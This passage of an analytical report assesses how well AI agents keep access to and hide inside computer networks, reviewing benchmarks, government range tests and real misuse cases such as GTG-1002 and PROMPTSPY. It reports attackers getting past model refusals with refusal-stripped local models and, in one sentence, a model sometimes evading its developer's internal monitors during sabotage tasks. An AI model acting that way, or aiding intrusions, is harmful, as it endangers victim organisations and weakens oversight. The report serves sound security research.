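The paper's list of individual successes partly supports this reconstruction. It includes the expected six evasion tasks, but also two vulnerability tasks, where the table allows only one. The groups are so small that one more success would have doubled the exploitation rate.

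### Was stealth really easier?

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence, and that AI's ability to help with them is a substantial and underestimated threat. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary for general readers, puts this more strongly, calling these areas "precisely where AI-powered approaches can be particularly effective". The evidence that evaluations often overlook these areas is much better than the evidence that models do well in them.

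For the structural reasons above, CTF benchmarks do neglect evasion and persistence, the two skills that the DeepMind researchers singled out. Other kinds of test neglect them less. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic questions that an attacker might put to an AI assistant, of which 23 involved evasion and 18 involved persistence. None involved Resource Development, the ATT&CK tactic that includes acquiring infrastructure, so on this evidence covert infrastructure was more neglected than either skill.

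The claim that models are particularly good at stealth rests mainly on the 40% success rate for operational security, which also comes from CTF tasks. An agent limited to 30 commands can show that it avoided a detector briefly, but not that it could keep access for months. The researchers suggest that the rate was high because stealth tasks didn't usually require a long series of perfectly typed commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash often made small syntax errors, such as inventing an option that a tool didn't have, and every additional command gave it another chance to make one.

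The six successful evasion tasks were also variations on just two jobs, finding a flag in a large file system and encrypting a large file system, without being detected. The paper gives the share of attempts that succeeded for each one:

| Job and type of detection | Model knew how detection worked | Model did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flag, simpler detection | 50% | 5% |
| Encrypting files, simpler detection | 44% | 10% |
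| Finding a flag, full security product | 10% | 10% |

A task evidently counted as solved even if the model succeeded only once in 20 attempts. If the model tried all 15 operational security tasks equally often, it succeeded in about 9% of attempts, which is much less impressive than 40%. Its success against the simpler detection also depended heavily on being told how the detection worked. A careful group can study its victim's defences in advance, as Volt Typhoon did, but that takes skill that the easier versions of these tasks did not require.

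The model succeeded more often at one exploitation task than at any of these, finding and exploiting a known flaw in a small web server in 66% of attempts. Much of the gap between 40% and 6.25% therefore comes from counting tasks solved at least once, which favours a group containing several versions of the same task.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives further reason for doubt. The researchers instructed an attacking agent to be stealthy, but it was so noisy that the defending agent readily detected it.

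The framework's own cost estimates also weaken the case for treating persistence as a bottleneck in attacks generally. In the final version's appendix, experts put installation, the stage at which an intruder secures continuing access, at only 3.2% of an attack's cost, and command and control at 6.4%. These are the lowest shares of the seven stages. If AI made both stages free, a $1 million attack would still cost $904,000. However, these stage-by-stage estimates are a poor guide to the long operations that need persistence most, because the main expense of a five-year campaign may be the upkeep that follows installation.

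### Exploitation since then

The ranking of skills in the 2025 results is now largely out of date because exploitation has improved so much. By the researchers' count, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 12 hard tasks, although their list of successes includes one rated hard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from a benchmark based on the same framework. The company doesn't say whether these were the same 12 tasks, and they may have covered more than exploitation, so the comparison is approximate. But Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 challenges in the benchmark's second version from start to finish.

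Other developers' models have gone further. Astra got a full score on ExploitBench. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used CTF benchmark, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. By July 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* was reporting that AI hacking skills had outgrown existing tests and that American agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for measuring those skills.

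A full score no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, but harder tasks still separate weaker ones. The two best models in Reflection AI's comparison solved 31 of the 50 tasks. Each model solved between one and six of the 14 hard tasks, and only one model solved the one expert task. The usual style of CTF is therefore still useful for evaluating open-weight models, at least, although *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) calls it obsolete as an evaluation tool. That paper, which describes an agent that dominated the 2025 competition circuit, argues more convincingly that developers who optimise for flags may build systems that are very good at finding flags but lack other security skills, so scores would rise faster than the ability they are supposed to represent.

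### Why evaluators still use puzzles

Puzzles are quick to run, and an evaluator can repeat them under identical conditions. The earlier version of the DeepMind paper records 1,270 attempts at its 50 tasks, or about 25 per task. With that many attempts, an evaluator can tell a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds once in 20 attempts. If each attempt lasted a month, 25 consecutive attempts at one task would take more than two years, and by then the model would be out of date.

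Capture-the-flag tasks are also easy to mark. A model either produces the flag or doesn't, so two evaluators with the same transcript will agree on the score. They would find it much harder to agree on how much noise is too much, and *StealthBench* builds on earlier work that uses AI models as judges. Private tasks also rule out memorised answers. The score still depends partly on the scaffold, the software around the model, and Reflection AI warns that a better one could raise Beam's result materially.

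Evaluators can keep some of these advantages without ending the test when the flag is captured. For instance, they could restart a machine and check automatically whether the intruder still has access. Attribution is harder to test this way, because whether an investigator would eventually name the right group depends on evidence from outside the test machine, other intrusions by the same group and how long the investigator keeps looking.

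## How well do AI agents keep access and stay hidden in tests?

In the main public test of persistence, the best AI agent kept its access in 42% of tasks on a standard scaffold, and in 13% of a smaller set of tasks after the researchers turned on the target's security controls. There is less evidence on stealth. Agents were noisy in the tests that measured it, and OpenAI's Astra was no better at evasion than its predecessor, although it was much better at exploitation. The strongest models can now take over a well-secured simulated company network in every attempt, but no security team was defending it.

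### A test that starts after the break-in

*CyberPersistBench*, which researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in September 2026, begins roughly where a CTF task ends. The agent already has limited access to a compromised machine in an isolated test environment and must make that access last. The researchers tell it what access it has, what the machine is like and what it has to achieve, but not which disruptions are coming or how they will check for success.

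The researchers confirmed with a reference solution that each of the 203 core tasks is solvable. They score every task on six cumulative levels, so an agent that fails level 4 gets no credit for level 5. The table gives the share of tasks that the best and worst agents completed at each level on the common scaffold.

| Level | What the evaluator confirms | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
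| 1 | The agent has built a valid component | 74.9% | 47.8% |
| 2 | The target system has accepted the component | 56.2% | 36.0% |
| 3 | The component works in normal conditions | 48.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | It still works after the agent loses its original login | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| 5 | It recovers when services restart or processes stop | 45.8% | 28.6% |
| 6 | It comes back after a full restart | 44.8% | 28.1% |
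| Final success | It passes every check, including one for damage to the machine | 42.4% | 27.6% |

Without hidden checks, an agent could appear to succeed when it hadn't, for example by leaving a record of working access from before the restart. The evaluator therefore issues a new random value at each disruption, which old evidence won't contain. The evaluator also traces what restarted the agent's component, and fails the attempt if it was a stray program the agent left running rather than the system's own machinery.

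A separate check confirms that the machine's legitimate services still work. Between 64.0% and 80.7% of tasks passed it, depending on the agent and scaffold. Because final success requires passing this check, the success rate is always slightly lower than the rate of reaching level 6. For example, DeepSeek-V4-pro reached level 6 in 40.9% of tasks but succeeded in only 37.9%. This strict requirement is realistic because an intruder who breaks a company's software gives its staff a reason to investigate.

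### Where the agents failed

The other three agents scored between the two in the table, with GLM-5.2 at 31.5%, DeepSeek-V4-pro at 37.9% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 40.4%. For all five agents, most failures came before the evaluator disrupted anything. The largest drop was between levels 1 and 2, where an agent had written a valid component but couldn't get the target system to adopt it. For every agent, more than 90% of the tasks that reached level 3 also reached level 6.

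The low success rates therefore mostly reflect footholds that never worked, and only occasionally ones that failed after a restart. That is mildly reassuring about the agents of mid-2026, but it also suggests that surviving the disruptions is the easier part of the benchmark. *CyberPersistBench* covers restarts thoroughly and simulates something close to a password change, but it has no defender who tries to remove the intruder.

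Agents did better on tasks where they could quickly see whether a step had worked. Average success across agents was between 40.0% and 47.5% in the four task categories with the most direct feedback, but 19.2% and 16.3% in two categories where feedback came late or indirectly. The researchers suggest feedback only as a possible explanation for the gap. If they are right, this matters for long campaigns, in which an intruder may not learn for weeks that something has failed.

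### How to read the scores

Each agent had three independent attempts at a task and needed only one success to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86 of the 203 tasks under this rule. Its success rate across all 609 attempts could be anywhere from 14% (one success for each solved task) to 42% (three successes for each). Best-of-three scoring is a reasonable way to test whether a model has a skill at all, but it is less reliable for predicting how the model would do in a real operation, where a failed first attempt may alert the defenders and end the campaign.

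The researchers also ran two of the models on their developers' own coding scaffolds, and the results look slightly better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.8% on OpenAI's Codex CLI, the highest figure in the paper. But the scaffold's safety rules blocked all three attempts at 22 tasks, which the researchers excluded from the score. The agent solved 81 of the remaining 181 tasks, five fewer than the same model solved on the common scaffold. Its score would be 39.9% if the blocked tasks counted as failures and 50.7% if it could have solved all of them.

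Refusals should be left out when measuring what the model can do, because an intruder may find a way around them, but counted as failures when measuring what an ordinary user could get from the product. This choice makes less difference for Claude Sonnet 5 on Anthropic's Claude Code, which solved 86 of 197 tasks (43.7%), because the researchers excluded only six tasks.

### Security controls and multiple machines

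For 128 of the tasks, the researchers compared results with and without security controls of a kind that real systems use. Success fell sharply for all five agents:

| Agent | Controls off | Controls on | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 tasks (40.6%) | 17 tasks (13.3%) | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 52 tasks (40.6%) | 14 tasks (10.9%) | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 tasks (34.4%) | 13 tasks (10.2%) | 70% |
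| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 tasks (33.6%) | 11 tasks (8.6%) | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 tasks (18.8%) | 7 tasks (5.5%) | 71% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, varies surprisingly little between agents. The controls reduced the strongest and weakest agents' successes by about the same proportion, so the agents that were better at persistence were hardly better at coping with defences. The researchers found that agents often mistook a deliberate block for an ordinary error and kept trying slight variations of the same action.

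*CyberPersistBench* calls this part of the test "active defense", but the controls are fixed rules that only block certain actions. A security team would also have seen the repeated failures and might have found the intruder because of them. The 13.3% success rate therefore probably overestimates how often the models in this test would succeed against a company with competent staff.

In a further 65 tasks, the agent starts on one machine and has to establish lasting access on others that it can't reach directly. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 10.8% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 29.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol installed something on at least one target in 64.6% of tasks, but on every target in only 33.8%. GLM-5.2 was well behind on the core tasks but solved 18 multi-machine tasks, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 19. A difference of one means little with so few tasks, and the two models did well on different types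 of network.

### What surviving a restart leaves out

*CyberPersistBench* is the best public evidence on whether AI agents can keep access, but it falls short of simulating a five-year campaign. The agent finishes its work before the disruptions begin, so it sets up access once and never has to maintain it. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, had to keep replacing its stolen login details. An agent could therefore score 100% without showing that it can notice when a foothold is about to fail and replace it in time.

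No run in the benchmark lasts for months. The evaluator can imitate some effects of time by restarting a machine as often in one session as a real one might restart in a year, but it can't imitate an administrator who becomes curious about an unfamiliar program or an investigator tipped off by another victim. The benchmark also gives no credit for stealth, so a foothold that any competent investigator would find in ten minutes scores the same as one that would stay hidden.

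The tested models are a limitation in the other direction, because GPT-5.6 Sol came before Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 is not in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos models. The scores therefore describe what widely used agents could do in September 2026. The strongest models may have been able to do more by the end of that year.

### Whole networks with nobody on guard

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests longer attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete many connected steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

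In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an AISI test range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

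AISI acknowledged that its ranges were easy because they had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. An agent could have set off an alert at all 32 steps and still received full marks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges.

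AISI's next published range partly addressed this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the range, its hardest to date, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI modelled likely threats to the network, put the design through a security review and planted no route to compromise. The agent therefore had to find a weakness the designers hadn't intended.

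GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent in *CyberPersistBench*, never solved it. Solving all 12 is stronger evidence of reliability than a best-of-three score. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of doing so.

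Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also lists three conditions that helped: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. Zero Energy is strong evidence that Astra can break into and take over a hardened network, but because there was no security team, it is little evidence on whether anyone would have noticed.

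Poor stealth may not matter much to some attackers. Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days. If a defender took that long to notice a five-hour attack, a thief or an extortionist would have finished more than 13 days earlier. Defenders might well notice a noisy AI agent sooner than a typical human intruder, but they would need to notice it the same day. Speed can therefore replace some stealth in a quick operation, but not in spying or pre-positioned sabotage, where taking over the network is only the start.

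There is no comparable figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's Zero Energy results cover three models, all from OpenAI, and AISI expects to test other developers' models. Anthropic reports that the slightly older Mythos 5.1 made large gains over its Opus 5 model on almost all of its cyber evaluations, but the four tests it names as examples mainly concern finding or exploiting software flaws.

### Ranges with an active defender

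In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight company-like networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys with no part in the intended attack. Four of the networks require some evasion. In some, another AI agent plays the defender, monitoring the network and reacting to suspicious behaviour. In one network, certain machines also restart during the attack, so the intruder must be able to get back in. This is a small test of persistence, although the paper doesn't score persistence separately.

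Attacking agents had at most two hours and 500 steps per network. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 31.7% over three attempts, while the next best system averaged 15.0%. A best-of-three rule like the one in *CyberPersistBench* would have raised GPT-5.5's score to 43.9%. The paper appeared in June 2026 and doesn't include Astra or any Mythos model.

The score in *AgentCyberRange* depends on how many machines the agent takes over. Detection doesn't directly lower the score, though a defender who reacts can make the rest of the attack harder. In the behavior Liu and colleagues observed, the agents were much better at getting past automatic blocks than at staying unnoticed. When antivirus software removed an agent's program, the agent could often alter it and quickly regain its position. But agents also kept touching honeypots, which are decoys that exist to raise an alarm, and they left warnings in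 the logs.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measured the effect of a defender more directly, by running the same attacks with and without one. The attackers achieved 41% to 100% of their goals in undefended networks and 0% to 55% against AI defenders. In one military scenario, an attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a company scenario, the defender made the attacker progress three times more slowly and take 45% fewer machines. Sessions lasted 60 minutes in one set of networks and had no fixed limit in the professional ones.

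These figures overstate how much being noisy hurt the attackers, because the defenders also hardened the machines during the attack, and a hardened machine can stop an attacker whether or not anyone has detected it. Some of the authors work for CYBER RANGES, a company that sells such simulated exercises, so they have some interest in concluding that ranges need to be more sophisticated. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, and *CyberPersistBench* found a similar drop from fixed controls alone.

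In one of the failed defences in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did, and removed some of the malware. But it didn't change the stolen login details, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Detection harms an intruder only if the defender then responds effectively, so a test that treats every alert as a defeat would underestimate the attacker.

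One trial on a real system gives weak evidence against the view that agents are noisy. AISI tested several frontier models on a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live version. One basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity. Because this was a single basic product, the result is better evidence that a noisy agent can go unnoticed where defences are poor, as they are in many organisations.

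### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular, which built the CTF tasks for Beam, also has a private set of longer tests called *CyScenarioBench*. The tests are set in invented organisations modelled on real incidents, with working applications, simulated employees and monitoring tools that respond to an attacker. The scenarios branch, so an agent has to choose a route, recover from mistakes and work out where each kind of access is useful. Irregular says the agent must also consider how to avoid alerts as it moves through a network.

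Irregular's earlier announcement, *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, stated that no model had solved any part of its scenario suite. That was long out of date by September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved six.

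CyScenarioBench probably comes closer to a real campaign than any other test here, but outsiders can't tell how much stealth contributed to the 59%. Irregular keeps the scenarios private and doesn't explain how detection affects the score. Stealth would be essential if a monitoring tool cut off agents it detected, but optional if the tool only logged them. Irregular also hasn't published how long a run lasts.

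### A flat score for evasion

Irregular does publish one score for evasion alone. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 short, well-defined tasks in three areas, and the two OpenAI models' average success rates were as follows:

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. The 52% is therefore an average over some tasks that Astra can do, perhaps quite reliably, and at least two that it never solved, so it isn't the chance that Astra would hide from any given defence.

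The lack of progress in evasion is more interesting than the level, because Astra improved in every other area that Irregular measured. Scores on network attack simulation had little room to rise, but the gain on FrontierCyber was the largest. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, which involve real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If evasion simply followed from general hacking ability, it should have risen too. Operational security looked like the easiest group of skills for a model in Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, but it was the hardest of three in Irregular's.

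These results cover one small group of tasks and two models from the same developer. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI states how many of the 22 challenges concern evasion, how long they last or whether a defender responds during them. The scores show that an evaluator can't safely infer a model's evasion skill from its exploitation score, but evasion skill could still change in the next model.

OpenAI also tested another kind of concealment and found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These monitors can read the model's written reasoning. A victim's security team has only the traces that an intruder leaves on its network, so success at evading one is poor evidence about evading the other.

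### Covert infrastructure and attribution

None of the tests described here scores an agent on building or running covert infrastructure, or on avoiding attribution. Liu and colleagues sort the techniques in their ranges into 12 categories, which include persistence and evasion but not covert infrastructure or attribution avoidance. A private test might cover these two skills, but neither AISI nor Irregular has published a score from such a test.

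An agent would need access to the outside world to obtain its own servers and accounts, and most evaluators deliberately prevent that. AISI allowed internet access in some range tests so that agents could find their own tools, and OpenAI lists those tests among the incidents in which its models reached the public internet under reduced safeguards.

The lack of a test for long-term access is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already treats such access as part of the danger. In its threat modelling for Astra, OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the effort needed to "sustain an intrusion". The accompanying cyber results are mostly about finding and exploiting flaws, and none measures how long Astra can keep access to a network. Astra can probably work for long enough to be tested on this. In one OpenAI test, it worked for 29 hours before its first success against a browser, then for another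 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

It is unclear how Astra would do on *CyberPersistBench*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while Astra always did, and a similar jump in persistence would make the 42.4% result badly out of date. Evasion, however, hardly changed between the two models. A substantial improvement on *CyberPersistBench* still seems more likely than not, because agents there failed mainly at getting a target system to accept a component, which looks more like an engineering problem than a stealth problem. Scores with security controls on are harder to predict, since better agents had no clear advantage there.

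The table below matches the tests to the four skills. "None reported" means that the evaluator has published no score for the skill, though a private test may cover it.

| Test | Keeping access | Avoiding detection | Covert infrastructure | Avoiding attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberPersistBench* | Scored, through restarts and loss of the original login | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
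| The Last Ones, by AISI | Not scored separately | Not scored, and alerts carry no penalty | Not scored | Not scored |
| Zero Energy, by AISI | None reported | None reported, with no security team watching | None reported | None reported |
| AgentCyberRange, by Liu and colleagues | Part of one network in eight, with no separate score | Part of four networks in eight, with no separate score | Not scored | Not scored |
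| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Not scored separately | Indirect, because a defender can stop the attack | Not scored | Not scored |
| CyScenarioBench, by Irregular | None reported | Monitoring tools respond, with an unpublished effect on the score | None reported | None reported |
| Atomic Challenges, by Irregular | None reported | Scored, in short tasks | None reported | None reported |

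## Do real attackers use AI for this work?

Real attackers use AI for tradecraft, but mostly while preparing an intrusion. In the largest public sample, a study of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking, most users had asked Claude for help evading defences. Only about one in 15 had used it to move through a victim's network. In 2026, several groups handed more of the live work to AI agents, including running infrastructure and setting up lasting access. But the published cases contain little evidence that an agent kept a foothold for long or stayed hidden.

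### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. The researchers left out other accounts banned in that period because they knew too little about the activity to match it to ATT&CK. They summarised what each user had done, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 of that version's tactics.

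| What the users did with Claude's help | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evaded defences in any way | 84.4% |
| Developed malware | 67.3% |
| Made files or code harder to recognise | 64.7% |
| Collected data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabled or weakened defences | 54.9% |
| Moved from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

The 84.4% figure for evasion covers both stealth and disabling defences, because version 18 predates MITRE's split of the Defense Evasion tactic. It also includes a lot of work attackers do before they touch a victim's network, such as disguising a malicious program. Someone who asks for help with that may want to stay hidden for years, or may only need the program to run once. The study therefore shows that evasion is a very common request, but not that most of these users were trying to stay in a network unnoticed.

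AI use was much rarer in the later stages of an attack. Together, moving through a network, gaining higher privileges, exfiltrating data and causing damage made up 8.7% of all observations, less than evasion alone. Moving through a network accounted for 0.7%, or roughly 97 observations from 54 accounts.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers rely less on AI once they are inside and have to adapt to a live environment. That is probably right, but the same figures could also arise if Claude refused more of this work, or if attackers did it with other tools that Anthropic couldn't see.

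The written analysis gives no overall share for persistence or C2, but both occurred, since the accounts covered every tactic. Web shells, small programs that let an intruder return to a compromised web server, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk users than in the whole group. The researchers also saw more specialised users building C2 infrastructure in the second half of the year.

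### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three signals: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the impact Anthropic observed or thought possible.

Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors instead. Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1, and a user with clear malicious intent (0.8) gets a lot of help building working malware (0.7) but has no known victim (0). Multiplying the signals gives 0, while adding them gives 1.5 out of a possible 3, or 50 on a 100-point scale if they have equal weight. Anthropic chose addition so that a case like this would still get its investigators' attention.

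Addition suits covert work especially well because a provider may never learn who a careful spy's victims are, and a multiplied score could treat that ignorance as safety. The disadvantage is that a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded or was likely to. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second, but this doesn't directly measure how many networks those users broke into. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

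Evasion was about as common among the highest-risk users as among the lowest. Hands-on work inside networks distinguished the highest-risk users. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique predicted a high score nearly as well.

The scoring may explain part of this result, because Anthropic gives its highest risk weights to activities such as moving through a network, stealing login details and installing web shells. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill. When they removed skill from the score, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with what remained, so the two shared about 8% of their variation. They describe no equivalent check for hands-on techniques. The ten-point gap therefore isn't independent evidence that someone who directs an AI inside a victim's network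 is more worrying than someone who asks it to disguise a file, although that judgement is still reasonable.

### GTG-1002

The clearest example of real attackers using AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100.

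GTG-1002 built a scaffold that let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, operate hacking tools by itself. According to Guru and colleagues, the AI linked reconnaissance, exploitation, movement through networks and data theft into one operation, and decided what to do next and which data to collect.

When Anthropic announced the campaign, it estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. People built the scaffold, chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the final choice of what to take. Somebody also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported login details that didn't work.

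Anthropic saw signs that GTG-1002 passed lasting access to other teams once the first intrusions had collected what the group wanted. If so, people took over at about the point where a long campaign begins. The case is strong evidence that an AI agent can carry out much of a real intrusion, but only weak evidence that one can maintain access for years.

Counting techniques would not have singled out this group. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A user who asks for 30 separate scripts and runs them by hand would have the same list of ATT&CK techniques as one whose agent carries out the same 30 steps and chooses their order. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that runs the operation, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

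### Building and running infrastructure

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the most direct case of AI help with covert infrastructure. APT27, a hacking group linked to China, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google judged from the program's features that it was probably for a relay network like the one Volt Typhoon used.

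Google's account doesn't establish whether the program worked or was ever used in an attack. APT27 was an established group that could presumably have written it without Gemini, so Gemini probably saved it time. But a capable group thought AI was worth using for a part of tradecraft that none of the public tests score.

By September, Google was reporting agents that ran infrastructure as well as helping to write it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* describes one campaign in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud resource and then to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. CyberInsider reported that the agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input. Their traffic came from the victim's legitimate cloud addresses, which may have made it harder to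 recognise as an attack.

The campaign succeeded in collecting thousands of third parties' login details, but such a short operation had little need for persistence. Google's researchers thought the agents' speed and independence were new, but not the methods.

SecurityBrief US describes an intruder in the same Google report who set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account and requested more graphics hardware to keep them running. This gives the intruder computing power at the victim's expense, without needing their own AI account. It could also make the intrusion harder to hide, because the victim organisation eventually receives the bill.

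Safeguards seem to interfere less with infrastructure work than with hacking. *BOSSAI*, an investigation that the security company Acronis published in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who set up 12 AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure, but they refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability, and several asked for proof that the work was legal.

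The operator then turned to models running on local hardware, with their refusals removed. These models were less capable, made frequent mistakes and produced more material than one person could handle. Because the operator had told the agents not to interrupt, some skipped potentially valuable targets, including a military base in Honduras, after deciding that they were out of scope. The operation still broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical data.

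Acronis counts the system that coordinated the agents as "infrastructure", so the case doesn't prove that commercial models will help to hide an operation. It does suggest that a model can refuse to help with the exploit and still assist the campaign. Another security company, Deepwatch, similarly reports that suspected Chinese state hackers who targeted American government bodies used AI to automate infrastructure deployment, reconnaissance and exploit writing. Its summary is second-hand and gives little sign of how well the automation worked.

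### Setting up lasting access

Cisco Talos, the research group of the networking company Cisco, has published the most detailed case involving persistence. In early 2026 it discovered UAT-10147, its name for a Chinese-speaking criminal group that breaks into web servers to manipulate search results and steal data. Cisco Talos found that the group used AI tools at many stages, from reconnaissance to keeping access. The tools wrote instructions for whole intrusions, including alternatives in case one way of keeping access failed. They also wrote programs that set up this access and checked that it worked.

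Talos could see all this because the group had left a server publicly accessible. One of the AI-written guides contained a record of an intrusion in progress, with details of the victim. Good documentation helps a team maintain many footholds, but it helps investigators just as much if they find it.

A follow-up four months later, *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026), made the group look less impressive. Chen examined 6,360 files from the exposed server, including target lists and scanning records covering more than 650,000 systems, but found "more limited" evidence of successful break-ins and persistence. Chen uses the case partly to illustrate what AI-assisted attacks can't yet do. For example, the group tried and failed to recover an encryption key.

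Talos judged that AI had probably created 209 of the files, or about 3%. The true share could be much higher, because the evidence for the rest was mixed or inconclusive. It is also hard to say how reliable that count is, because Talos used language models in its analysis and found that their conclusions about who or what had written a file needed much more human checking than their summaries did.

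Some malware calls an AI model while it runs. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini for concealment and persistence, and Google Cloud listed it as experimental in November 2025. Google's May 2026 report covers PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that used Gemini to help it remain on a phone. The backdoor's developers had also prepared for defenders to block parts of their infrastructure.

PROMPTSPY shows that attackers have tried using a model to handle persistence directly. Google doesn't report how long the program survived on phones. Google disabled the assets associated with the activity and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store. A backdoor that depends on somebody else's AI service also has a weakness that ordinary backdoors don't, because the provider may notice its requests and cut them off.

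### Fast and noisy agents

Google's November report contains the case that attracted the most attention. Russian-speaking hackers built a system that monitors security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, writes an exploit and uses it on sites that haven't updated yet. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The targets appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites.

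How independent the system was depends on what counts as the attack. Otto writes that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, describes Google's current threat level as one where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both accounts can be true, because people built the system and gave it access to AI models, and it could then break into websites without their involvement.

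The hackers evidently wanted lasting access. Investigators found scripts for exploring networks and installing web shells, including one that removed rival attackers' web shells. But Google concluded that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. That trade-off makes sense for someone attacking many websites at once, who can lose most of the footholds and still have many left.

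Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found agents easy to trace. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents automated intrusions across several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools and left "distinct operational traces". In a separate case, Unit 42 found that a Chinese-speaking hacker used an agent that chose targets, found exploit tools and started attacks without help, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation.

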